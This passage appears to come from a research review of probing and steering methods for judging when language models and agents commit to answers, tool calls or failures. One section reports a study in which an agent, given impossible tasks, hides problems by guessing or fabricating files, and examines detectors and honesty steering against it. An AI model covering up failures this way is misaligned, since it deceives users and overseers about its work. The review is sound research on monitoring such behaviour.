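| Activation oracle | One token or a chosen span | Question-and-answer data about activations | Infers the answer, or has a blind spot |
| Natural language autoencoder | One token, but usually a sample of them | Machine-written summaries, then unlabelled text | Omits the fact or invents it |

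## How early is a conclusion readable during reasoning, and has the model decided by then?

The payments agent reads in step 4 that the supplier is barred, but it has to work out whether to pay. A conclusion like this has no clear entry date, because no line in the context states it. Most of the evidence on when conclusions form comes from models that write out their reasoning on a test question before answering. A reader can often predict the answer long before the model writes it, but the model may still abandon that answer, so early detection doesn't show that the model has decided.

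### Recall questions and science questions

In March 2026, *Reasoning Theater* compared three methods of predicting which of four options a model would eventually choose: an attention probe, forced answering, and a second model that monitored the text. It tested them on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

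On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On the science questions, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions show the difference within one dataset. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the first word of reasoning, and this hardly changed. For the other question, the model had to work out what a line of Python would print. The probe came to give a probability of about 90% to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model noticed that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe switched to another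 option at about the same time. A first-crossing rule with a threshold of 0.85 would have dated the Python 2 answer, which the model later abandoned.

Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's recall answers, a linear probe on single tokens was right only 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, so memorising questions does not explain the real probe's accuracy. The model apparently does not keep its answer readable at every token, so a researcher using only single-token probes would have found almost no early answers in the same activations.

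To compare the readers over time, the study fitted a smooth curve to each one's accuracy over the course of the reasoning. It then took the difference between the slopes of two curves at regular intervals and averaged it:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
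| gpt-oss-120b, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that the probe was 42 percentage points more accurate than the monitor. If a probe's accuracy rose steadily from 80% to 90% over the reasoning and the monitor's rose from 10% to 90%, the slopes would be 0.1 and 0.8, a difference of 0.7. If the probe instead rose from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the difference would be 0, although the probe would be 30 points ahead throughout. The 0.012 for science questions therefore means that the text and the activations became more informative at about the same rate. Part of the monitor's lag on recall questions may also come from its instructions, which favoured "N/A" over an early guess.

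Answers were readable earlier in larger models. Among smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the best probe's average accuracy on recall questions rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Larger models probably know more of the answers outright. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the most advanced models can solve more and more hard problems with no visible reasoning. Early conclusions may therefore extend to hard questions.

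A model's written reasoning gives some indication of whether its answer is still open. In 215 of 522 recall answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in those answers, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the study could not establish whether such remarks come before or after a shift in the probe's output. The order varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the window, so these remarks do not show when the model's internal answer changed.

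The probe could also save computation by stopping the reasoning once its confidence reached a threshold. On recall questions, a threshold of 95% let DeepSeek-R1 keep 97% of its accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On science questions, a threshold of 80% kept 97% of the accuracy with 50% fewer tokens. The study's summary instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, at similar accuracy. The remaining text therefore rarely improved the answer, but these averages don't show in which runs it mattered, as it did in the one about Python.

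### Tool decisions before any reasoning

Choosing an action is closer to what an agent does than choosing among exam answers. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) studied whether a model would call a tool. Each example contained a user's request and a list of available tools. The model could call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or say it could not help.

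They recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning began and labelled them by whether the model later called a tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. A logistic probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three. A single token was enough, perhaps because they trained a separate probe for each position, whereas the linear probe in *Reasoning Theater* had to work at any position in the reasoning.

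The AUROC dropped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final probes made the same prediction in over 80% of cases. Dating every decision to the start would therefore be wrong for up to a fifth of the runs, in which the apparent choice changed. The early probe may also have detected features of the request, such as an empty list of tools, that make the outcome predictable whether or not the model has decided.

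To test whether the signal had any influence, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average activation before "no tool" runs from the average before "tool" runs. They added the resulting direction to induce calls and subtracted it to suppress them. Across their settings they report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions. The rates at the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, were:

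| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

The model's reasoning usually supported the changed decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play songs. Under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of these the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions.

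These flips show that the direction influences the decision, but not when. The researchers derived the direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it throughout the prompt and everything the model wrote afterwards. Steering also induced far more tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call with reasoning on than with it off (62% against 29%), so much of the effect may have come through the reasoning. Steering only the last prompt token in some runs and only the later tokens in others would help show when the decision could be influenced.

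### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026) looks for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. It cuts the reasoning after every sentence, forces an answer and records the model's confidence *p*ᵢ in that answer. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

*i*\* = the *i* for which *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁ is greatest

Every run has a largest rise, so this formula would return a boundary even if confidence grew evenly. The evidence for a real boundary is that, for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. However, the study kept only runs in which the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Selecting for a large overall rise makes a jump easier to find.

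The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, it came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, some runs passed through other answers that the model would have given with fairly high confidence but later dropped. High confidence at one moment was therefore not enough to identify the final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, runs that passed through other answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for runs that went straight to the final answer.

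The study also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. When it changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when it changed the same share after the boundary. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Changing only the later numbers made it easier for the model to keep its answer, because it could still read the intact reasoning up to the boundary. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text had some effect.

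Finding the boundary this way requires a forced answer after every sentence. The researchers therefore trained an attention probe on MATH-500 to recognise, from the activations, when the model would already give its final answer. The probe fired when it had detected this for two sentences in a row:

| Model | Fired too early, MATH-500 | Fired too early, other tasks | Fired exactly at the boundary, all tasks |
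|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 3–20% | 20–27% |
| Gemma 4 | 16% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0–21% | 4–25% |

The probe usually fired after the boundary, so its date is more often late than early. But on some tasks it fired too early in about a fifth of runs, and a monitor that stopped the model at that point could have cut off reasoning that still mattered.

Even an exact boundary shows only what the model would answer if stopped there. The researchers point out that forcing an answer pushes the model to settle when it might have kept deliberating. They did not test agents, which often have no single final answer. The payments agent has to decide which invoice to process, which checks to run and whether to pay, and each choice could have its own boundary.

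### Is the probe reading the next word?

A model that weighs several options has to write their names. Suppose the payments agent compares suppliers A, B and C before choosing one. Just before it writes "B", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. If it eventually chooses B, a probe for the final choice would be right at that token even if the agent had not yet decided.

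*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) separated the two signals. The researchers wrote logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appeared once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features did not reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. The researchers selected the 353 correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one, and read the activations at the token just before the wrong name.

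At those tokens they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate that the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. The two targets always differed, so a probe could not succeed at one by reading the other. Chance also differed, because the next name was always a wrong candidate, which left one fewer option:

| Target | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
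| Candidate named next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The first probe beat chance by 73.2 points and the second by 3.5, too little to meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. The difference, which they call the emission gap, was about 70 points, compared with 57.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. They repeated the test on four other layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At layer 16, neither target was readable. From layer 20 on, the next name was readable with over 90% accuracy, while accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance.

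The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, accuracy was 18.2%. It rose to 39.3% at four tokens before and 85.7% at one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. In these puzzles, a researcher who took the first strong reading as the moment of decision would mostly have been detecting that the model was about to write the answer.

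To test whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues planted an answer by adding the vector for the correct candidate's name to the activations. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. If the model represented its final answer in the same form, the signal was weaker than a thirtieth of full strength, but the model could have represented the answer in another form.

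In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of these runs, against 0.3% without any intervention. This fits the view that the activations control the next word without determining the conclusion. But an activation just before a name must affect that name, and the researchers had not decided in advance what would count as no effect on the final answer. They had also planned a steering experiment, which included a check that steering right where the model gives its answer would change that answer. It did so in none of 400 cases, so they drew no causal conclusion from the experiment.

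### A setting in which the final answer dominates

The same study contains a counterexample. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using attention probes to predict either the model's final answer or the next option letter it would mention. They scored the probes throughout the reasoning, wherever the two targets differed. Both were readable, but the final answer was much more so. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess by 62.8 points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0.

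The probe could read the model's final answer before the model had mentioned any option letter, beating the fixed guess by 40.2 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself. It was also not just copying the most recently mentioned letter, which would have gained only 17.5 points.

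The two advantages can't be compared directly as amounts of information, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run and a probe needs to identify it only once, while the next letter keeps changing. It is also unclear why the order reversed, since the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. The researchers tried to separate these factors by testing both models on both tasks. On the logic puzzles, the new probe did not reliably learn to predict the next name in either model, so that half of the comparison produced no valid results. On the MMLU questions, an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B, the model from the original puzzle experiment, also favoured the final answer at the one layer with valid results. This hints that the choice of model does not explain the reversal, but the effects of the task, the positions and the probe still can't be separated.

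The result partly supports *Reasoning Theater*, in that final answers to exam questions can be readable early for reasons other than the next word. An earlier attempt by the same researchers did not reproduce that paper's early readings. It used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and a probe given only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe was 29.4% accurate, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common answer.

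A study that dates a decision should also train a second probe at the same tokens to predict which candidate the agent will write next, with its own chance level. In the payments run, a probe for the decision to pay should still work at tokens where the agent is about to write "hold". Without that check, the date given for the decision could just be when the agent wrote a word while considering an option.

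### Answers that the model loses again

A model that gives the correct answer when forced to answer partway through its reasoning may be unable to give it again a few sentences later. This weakens the evidence from a correct forced answer, which otherwise seems stronger than a probe's because the model itself gives the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, from three stages of training on adding four-digit and six-digit numbers. Dalton cut off the written calculations at many points and made the model give the sum immediately.

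In runs that ended with the correct sum, the models could often give it before any reasoning. A few steps into the calculation they mostly could not, and near the end they could again. The partial text may have led the models to give an intermediate number instead, such as the total of one column. Dalton counted a run as committed only from the point after which every forced answer was correct. Halfway through the reasoning, between 0% and 18.8% of runs had reached that point, depending on which stage had written the reasoning and which one answered. At 80% of the way through, no more than 44.4% had.

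This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single jump, but the two studies selected different runs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* discarded every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the runs in which an answer can be available, disappear and return. Dalton's definition also fails to count a model as committed when it has firmly settled on a wrong sum.

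Dalton concludes that an answer can be decodable before the model would give it. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its successful probes read the carries (the digits that pass from one column to the next), while its probes for the digits of the sum did no better than always guessing the most common digit. At points where the model could not produce the answer, the probes could therefore read information needed for the answer, but not the answer itself.

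*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to showing a readable answer that the model then rejects. Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Just before the model gave its recommendation, an activation oracle was used to predict whether it would be "walk" or "drive". In five of six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle predicted "walk", although on unrelated texts it output "drive" 83% of the time. Walking may have been the model's default until late in the reasoning. This is weak evidence, because there were only six runs and the oracle was unreliable on them. Even when it received the activations of the recommendation itself, it output "drive" in only three.

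### Commitment as a stable preference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without a probe. They first fix a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the wordings that count as each. At every token *t* before the answer appears, they calculate how probable the model considers each answer as a continuation, and take the difference of the logarithms:

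δₜ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

A positive δₜ means that the model prefers "yes". The commitment time is the first token from which the model prefers its eventual answer without switching before it gives that answer. The magnitude of δₜ at that token must also be at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88% for the preferred answer.

Suppose the payments agent is choosing between "pay" and "hold", a researcher takes a reading at every tenth token, and the agent writes "pay" at token 65. Positive values favour "pay":

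| Token | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.4 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

A first-crossing rule would date the decision to token 20, but the preference reverses at token 30. "Pay" stays ahead from token 40 onward, and its margin is large enough from token 50. The agent therefore commits at token 50, which gives a lead time of 15 tokens.

An alternative test is to let the model continue from token 20 and check whether it reaches the same answer. This is uninformative if the model always writes its most probable token, because it will repeat the rest of its run exactly and the answer will seem fixed from the first token.

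Zhang and colleagues tested their definition on short arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines of working before its verdict. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. In a stricter replication, the lead was shorter but still positive. The preference matched the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In eight runs of one task, the model committed to a wrong verdict, on average about 19 tokens before stating it.

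The definition makes commitment precise, but it depends on the chosen wordings, and researchers can apply it only in retrospect, because nobody can know at token 20 whether the preference will reverse at token 30. A stable preference also may not control the outcome. When the researchers steered the activations, δ shifted slightly, but the final answer did not reliably change.

### When could we say that the agent had decided?

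Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the payments agent had decided by the end of step 6 to pay the barred supplier. Four measurements together would justify it:

| Measurement at step 6 | Explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
| A probe reads "pay" better than a text classifier can, including where the next option named is "hold" | The probe detects the wording or the next word |
| Forced to choose at once, under several phrasings, the model prefers "pay" by a clear margin | The information is there, but the model does not yet favour paying |
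| The preference lasts until step 9, and nearly all randomly sampled continuations from step 6 end in payment | "Pay" is a passing guess |
| Changing the activations in step 6 alone stops the payment, and an unrelated change of equal size does not | The signal accompanies the decision without influencing it |

Dalton similarly recommends comparing probes with the model's own preference, the persistence of that preference and the effect of interventions. None of the experiments above combined all four measurements. The effect of interventions is the hardest to measure, and a failed intervention is difficult to interpret because the agent may store its decision in several places or the researcher may have changed the wrong one.

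Persistence is also harder to test in an agent, because the agent keeps receiving new information. If the legal department forbids the payment in step 7 and the agent then prefers to hold it, the agent may well have decided in step 6 to pay and then changed its mind for a good reason. The researcher should test persistence on continuations in which nothing relevant arrives after step 6. Otherwise, an agent that responds properly to new evidence would look as if it had never decided.

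## What do probes find in agents that work over many steps?

Researchers who probe an agent's run have to choose which facts, plans or results to label, whereas an exam question has one final answer for a probe to look for. Most have labelled how the run ends, because that is easy to check afterwards. Probes trained on such labels can sometimes forecast trouble many steps ahead, but the forecast alone does not show what the agent has represented.

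### Predicting a cover-up

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (October 2026), Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, tasks that it could not complete as asked. For example, a tool was broken, or a file was missing or lacked the necessary information. The agent was not told to deceive, and it could either report the problem or hide it by guessing, quietly using another source, or making up the file. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs in each set.

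The detector uses only activations from before the decisive step, at which the agent first fabricates something or admits the problem. At each layer, it averages the activations over the tokens the agent wrote in each step, then over the steps. This turns a run into a set of vectors *G*, one per layer. The detector also learns a kernel *k*, a function that measures how similar two runs are, and training adjusts *k* to separate the honest runs from the deceptive ones. It scores a new run by its distance from each group, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. For a single run, the formula simplifies to

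*s*(*G*) = 2 × [average *k* with deceptive runs − average *k* with honest runs] + constant

A run scores high if it resembles the deceptive training runs more than the honest ones. The kernel contains a neural network, so the detector is more flexible than a linear probe and could itself compute more of the distinction between deceptive and honest runs.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 when it used all the steps before the decisive one. A detector trained and tested without the last seven of those steps reached 0.904, using activations from no later than eight steps before the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome.

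Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on the beginnings of runs. Each detector had been trained on runs with a different number of final steps removed. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is close to chance, and 0.800 after ten.

### Why the two clocks disagree

Both clocks describe the same material. If a run has *m* steps before the decisive one, removing the last seven leaves the first *m* − 7:

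| Steps before the decisive one | Steps left after removing seven |
|---|---|
| 8 | The first step |
| 12 | The first 5 |
| 20 | The first 13 |

The score of 0.904 therefore combines beginnings of different lengths, while the score of 0.512 covers only the first step. The two scores are compatible if most of the runs behind the higher one were long enough that their beginnings included many steps.

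The set of runs also changes. A run with seven or fewer steps before the decisive one has no steps left after the removal, and a run with fewer than ten cannot appear in the ten-step result. Li and colleagues do not report how many runs remain in each comparison, but they say that long runs come especially from two of the five task types, where the agent works through several stages and can search for alternatives or retry.

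These long runs may be easier to classify. All eight detectors scored highest on test runs with the last seven steps removed. Even the detector trained on complete windows scored 0.899 on these shortened runs, compared with 0.894 on complete windows. The late steps may add noise to the average, but a change in the set of runs would have the same effect. Scoring the same long runs at every cut would distinguish between these explanations.

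The low score at the first step is also hard to interpret. The researchers kept the detectors fixed so that retraining could not cause the rise. But they had trained the detectors on averages over longer stretches, and the average of a single opening step may be unlike anything in that training data. A detector trained on first steps might find a signal that these eight missed.

At step 5 of a live run, nobody knows whether the agent will lie eight steps later, so the result with steps counted from the start of the run better indicates what a monitor could achieve.

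It is also unclear how much information the activations add beyond the text, because the study reports no classifier that uses only the text of the same steps. For example, an agent might write that it will "prepare a placeholder" several steps before it presents the placeholder as a real file, and a careful reader could take that as a warning.

Finally, the decisive step marks when the outcome became visible, which can be far from when it became likely. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that language-model judges had labelled as mistakes. The judges identified the step that decided the outcome in only 7 of 188 answers.

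The same method could show when a lie becomes likely. Suppose nearly all continuations from step 3 end in a lie, which becomes visible at step 12. A detector that fires at step 4 fires eight steps before the lie is visible, but one step after the lie was already almost certain.

### Steering the agent towards honesty

Li and colleagues also tested whether the difference in activations between honest and deceptive runs affects behaviour. They subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs within each task type, then averaged the results across types. When the detector flagged a run, they added the resulting direction to the activations at every layer for the rest of the run.

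The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The share of honest outcomes over the whole test set rose from 50% to 71.6%, which is evidence that the direction influences what the agent does. However, 13 of the 48 honest runs became deceptive even though the steering pushed towards honesty. This suggests that some runs were so close to the borderline that almost any disturbance would change them. The study reports no comparison with an unrelated direction of the same size, so we cannot tell how many of the 121 conversions depended on this particular direction.

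The intervention does not show when the agent began intending to deceive, either. Steering towards honesty could make an agent admit a failure whether or not it was already going to lie. The steering also continued until the end of the run, so it could have taken effect at any later step.

### Recognising a hard task

A predictor can forecast failure well without detecting anything about the particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example with two tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the easier task and 0.9 to every run of the harder one, without using any information from the runs themselves. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly and 1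 incorrectly, and ties on 18, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score.

Large benchmarks make the problem worse because nearly all pairs compare runs from different tasks or models (more than 99.93% in the collections the study examined). A predictor given only the difficulty of each task for each model had an AUROC of up to 0.945. Among attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on activations were also weak early in the run, though prediction improved later. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

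Li and colleagues' deception detector may partly be detecting scenarios in which this model tends to lie. They generated many scenarios and had the model always choose its most probable token, so repeated attempts at one scenario would come out almost the same. The detector's training discourages it from using differences between the five task types, but not between scenarios of the same type. The near-chance result after one step counts against this explanation, since the agent has read the task by then. But in some scenarios, the difficulty may become clear only when the agent meets the obstacle.

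Difficulty may also explain why forecasts become accurate at different times. In *Doomed from the Start*, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had an AUROC of 0.81 after the first round of TextCraft, a crafting game. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same model's probe started at 0.591 and reached 0.896 by the third round. A crafting task may look hard from the start, while a shopping task may become hard only after the agent has seen the products. The later WebShop figures also exclude episodes that had already ended, so the scores do not all come from the same set of runs.

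### Goal drift and the step number

*Goal-Drift Probes* (ICML 2026) reports the highest score among these forecasts. The study was designed to anticipate when an agent loses track of its objective. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and a linear probe predicted three steps in advance that a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989.

The step number could account for part of such a score. An agent can fail by using up its allowed steps, while a successful run stops as soon as the task is done. A reading taken three steps before the end therefore tends to come later in failed runs than in successful ones, and the probe could tell them apart by detecting how long a run has lasted.

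To test this, the researchers removed the linear effect of the step number from the activations. The usual way is to fit a straight line to each entry of the activation vector and keep what remains:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ − (*c* + *t*·*d*)

Here *t* is the step number, and *c* and *d* are vectors fitted by least squares. After the correction, the AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so a linear count of steps explains little of the result.

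The correction removes only linear effects of the step number. Suppose one entry of the vector is 0 through step 39 and 1 from step 40 onwards. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line removes the entry's correlation with the step number, but a probe can still use the remaining jump at step 40 to detect late steps. A stricter test would compare failed and successful runs at the same step, which would also remove nonlinear effects.

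The probe averaged 0.99 on types of task that were absent from its training data, but scored 0.88 to 0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds. A new seed should matter less than a new type of task, so part of the original score may reflect something specific to the first collection. The result also held for another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98.

It is less certain that the probe detects drift. The researchers trained separate directions for different kinds of failure and found them very similar, with cosines of at least 0.79 (a cosine of 1 means two directions are identical). They interpret this as one general signal that the agent is about to fail. Such a signal could appear when the agent has forgotten its goal, or when it remembers the goal but cannot find the right object.

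Another of their probes measured something closer to the agent's goal, which was the task it was working on. The probe identified the task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, an average that gives each task equal weight. If this signal faded before failures but not before successes, the point at which it faded could show when the agent lost its goal, which the forecast of failure does not show.

### What a coding agent represents about its program

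Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained logistic probes on coding agents' activations to predict the test results of the program being edited. Each edit can fix or break the program, so they saved and tested every version. They collected 22,714 runs from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,231 tasks from the SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro benchmarks. The median run had 52 steps.

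They labelled four properties of the current program: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than the original program, and whether it fails any test that the original passed. The best probes for whether the program passes its tests had these AUCs:

| Model | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
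| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The signal was strongest in the middle layers. Probes trained on one benchmark had a lower AUC on the other, but it stayed above chance, at 0.65 to 0.78 on the best layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50, which rules out a fault in the evaluation, but the probes trained on the true labels could still rely on something that only correlates with the label.

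The parsing results show how such a correlate can raise a probe's score. On SWE-Bench-Pro, the probe for Laguna-XS.2 had an AUC of 0.760 at the first layer, almost as high as its best score of 0.779. The first layer has done little processing, so the probe probably did not rely on the model's analysis of the program. It may have relied on the programming language, because this benchmark includes several languages and some fail to compile more often than others. The probe scored close to chance when applied to SWE-Bench-Verified, which contains mostly valid Python programs.

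Correctness probes gained more from the later layers. For Qwen3.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro, the AUC rose from 0.664 at the first layer to 0.832 at layer 31. This is consistent with the model working something out about the program, but a probe could also score well in simpler ways.

Before the first edit, the program is the faulty version that the agent has to fix, so every correctness label is negative. A probe can therefore score higher by detecting that the agent has not edited anything yet. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the readings in a dataset come before the first edit, and half of the later readings come from correct programs. A quarter of all readings are then positive, all of them after an edit, and two thirds of the negative readings come before one. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened would have an AUC of 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 ≈ 0.83, without any information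 about whether the edit works.

Real runs will have other proportions, so this calculation does not explain away the result, but it does show that an AUC of 0.83 needs to be compared with that of a classifier given only the step number and the number of edits so far. Task difficulty could also contribute to the AUC, because some tasks end in a correct program far more often than others. Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task in the same split, but a probe can still learn general signs of difficulty that also appear in new tasks.

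### Does the probe see 25 steps ahead?

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program *k* steps later. They call the distance at which this still works the agent's latent programming horizon. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for full correctness on the best layer was approximately:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
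| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The values at 0 differ from the earlier ones because this test excludes the last 50 steps of every run, which removes shorter runs entirely. Only 12,183 of the 22,714 runs reached 50 steps. A version limited to at most 15 steps ahead kept at least 90% of the runs and showed the same decline, so these exclusions do not seem to cause the overall pattern.

The researchers conclude that the agent represents programs it has not yet written. But the median run contains only two edits, and each label stays the same until the next edit. The program 25 steps from now may therefore still be the current one, in which case a probe that reads only the current program can also predict the future one.

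A short calculation shows how well such a probe could do. Take all the readings after which the program will be correct *k* steps later, and let *a* be the share in which it is already correct. Let *b* be the corresponding share among readings after which it will be incorrect. If the probe's score depends only on whether the current program is correct, its AUC for the later program is

AUCₖ = ½ + (*a* − *b*)(AUC₀ − ½)

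On SWE-Bench-Pro, AUC₀ is about 0.82, so an AUC of 0.65 at 25 steps requires *a* − *b* to be about 0.47. For example, 55% of the programs that will be correct could be correct already, along with 8% of those that will be incorrect. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a difference of about 0.19 would be enough. Silva and colleagues do not report these shares, but such values are plausible when agents edit rarely and seldom break a working program.

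The slow decline after 25 steps is also consistent with the probe detecting task difficulty. Persistence should weaken as edits accumulate, but a hard task stays hard for the whole run, so a probe that detects difficulty could remain slightly above chance at any distance.

A researcher could separate foresight from these alternatives by using only readings taken when the program fails its tests and at least one edit remains before the target step. Comparing attempts at the same task at the same step number would hold the current label, the step and the task's difficulty constant. The researcher could then test whether the activations predict which attempts the next edit will fix. The agents made up to ten attempts at each task, which provides plenty of data for this comparison. On SWE-Bench-Verified, *Disentangling Task Difficulty* reports 203 tasks with both successful and failed attempts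 for Laguna-XS.2 and 174 for Qwen3.6.

A probe that passed this test would also have to beat a classifier that reads the agent's text up to that point. Coding agents often describe an edit before making it, and a reader could judge from the description whether the edit is likely to work. Silva and colleagues note that their results concern what the activations contain, not whether the agent uses it. They leave steering to future work.

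### A mistake just before the agent makes it

Fewer other events can intervene when forecasting only the next action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) examines an agent that invents parts of a web page. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of the actions available on each page and was instructed to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it produced an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

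A linear probe at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything in that step, predicted these mistakes with an AUC of 0.80. The signal was much stronger later in the step, when the agent was about to specify the page element.

Steering also worked better at the later point. Just before the agent specified an element, pushing the activations away from the mistake corrected 85.4% of invented actions and spoiled 7.0% of valid ones. At the end of the prompt, the best setting corrected 41.5% and spoiled 10.8%. The test was small, since the reported percentages fit a set of only 41 invented actions, but the results suggest that the early signal gave the researchers less control over the action.

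The direction also depended on how the prompt presented the actions. When the researchers replaced a JSON list with a numbered list, the same steering corrected only 58.1% of mistakes, and the probe's accuracy fell. Part of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to the layout of the list.

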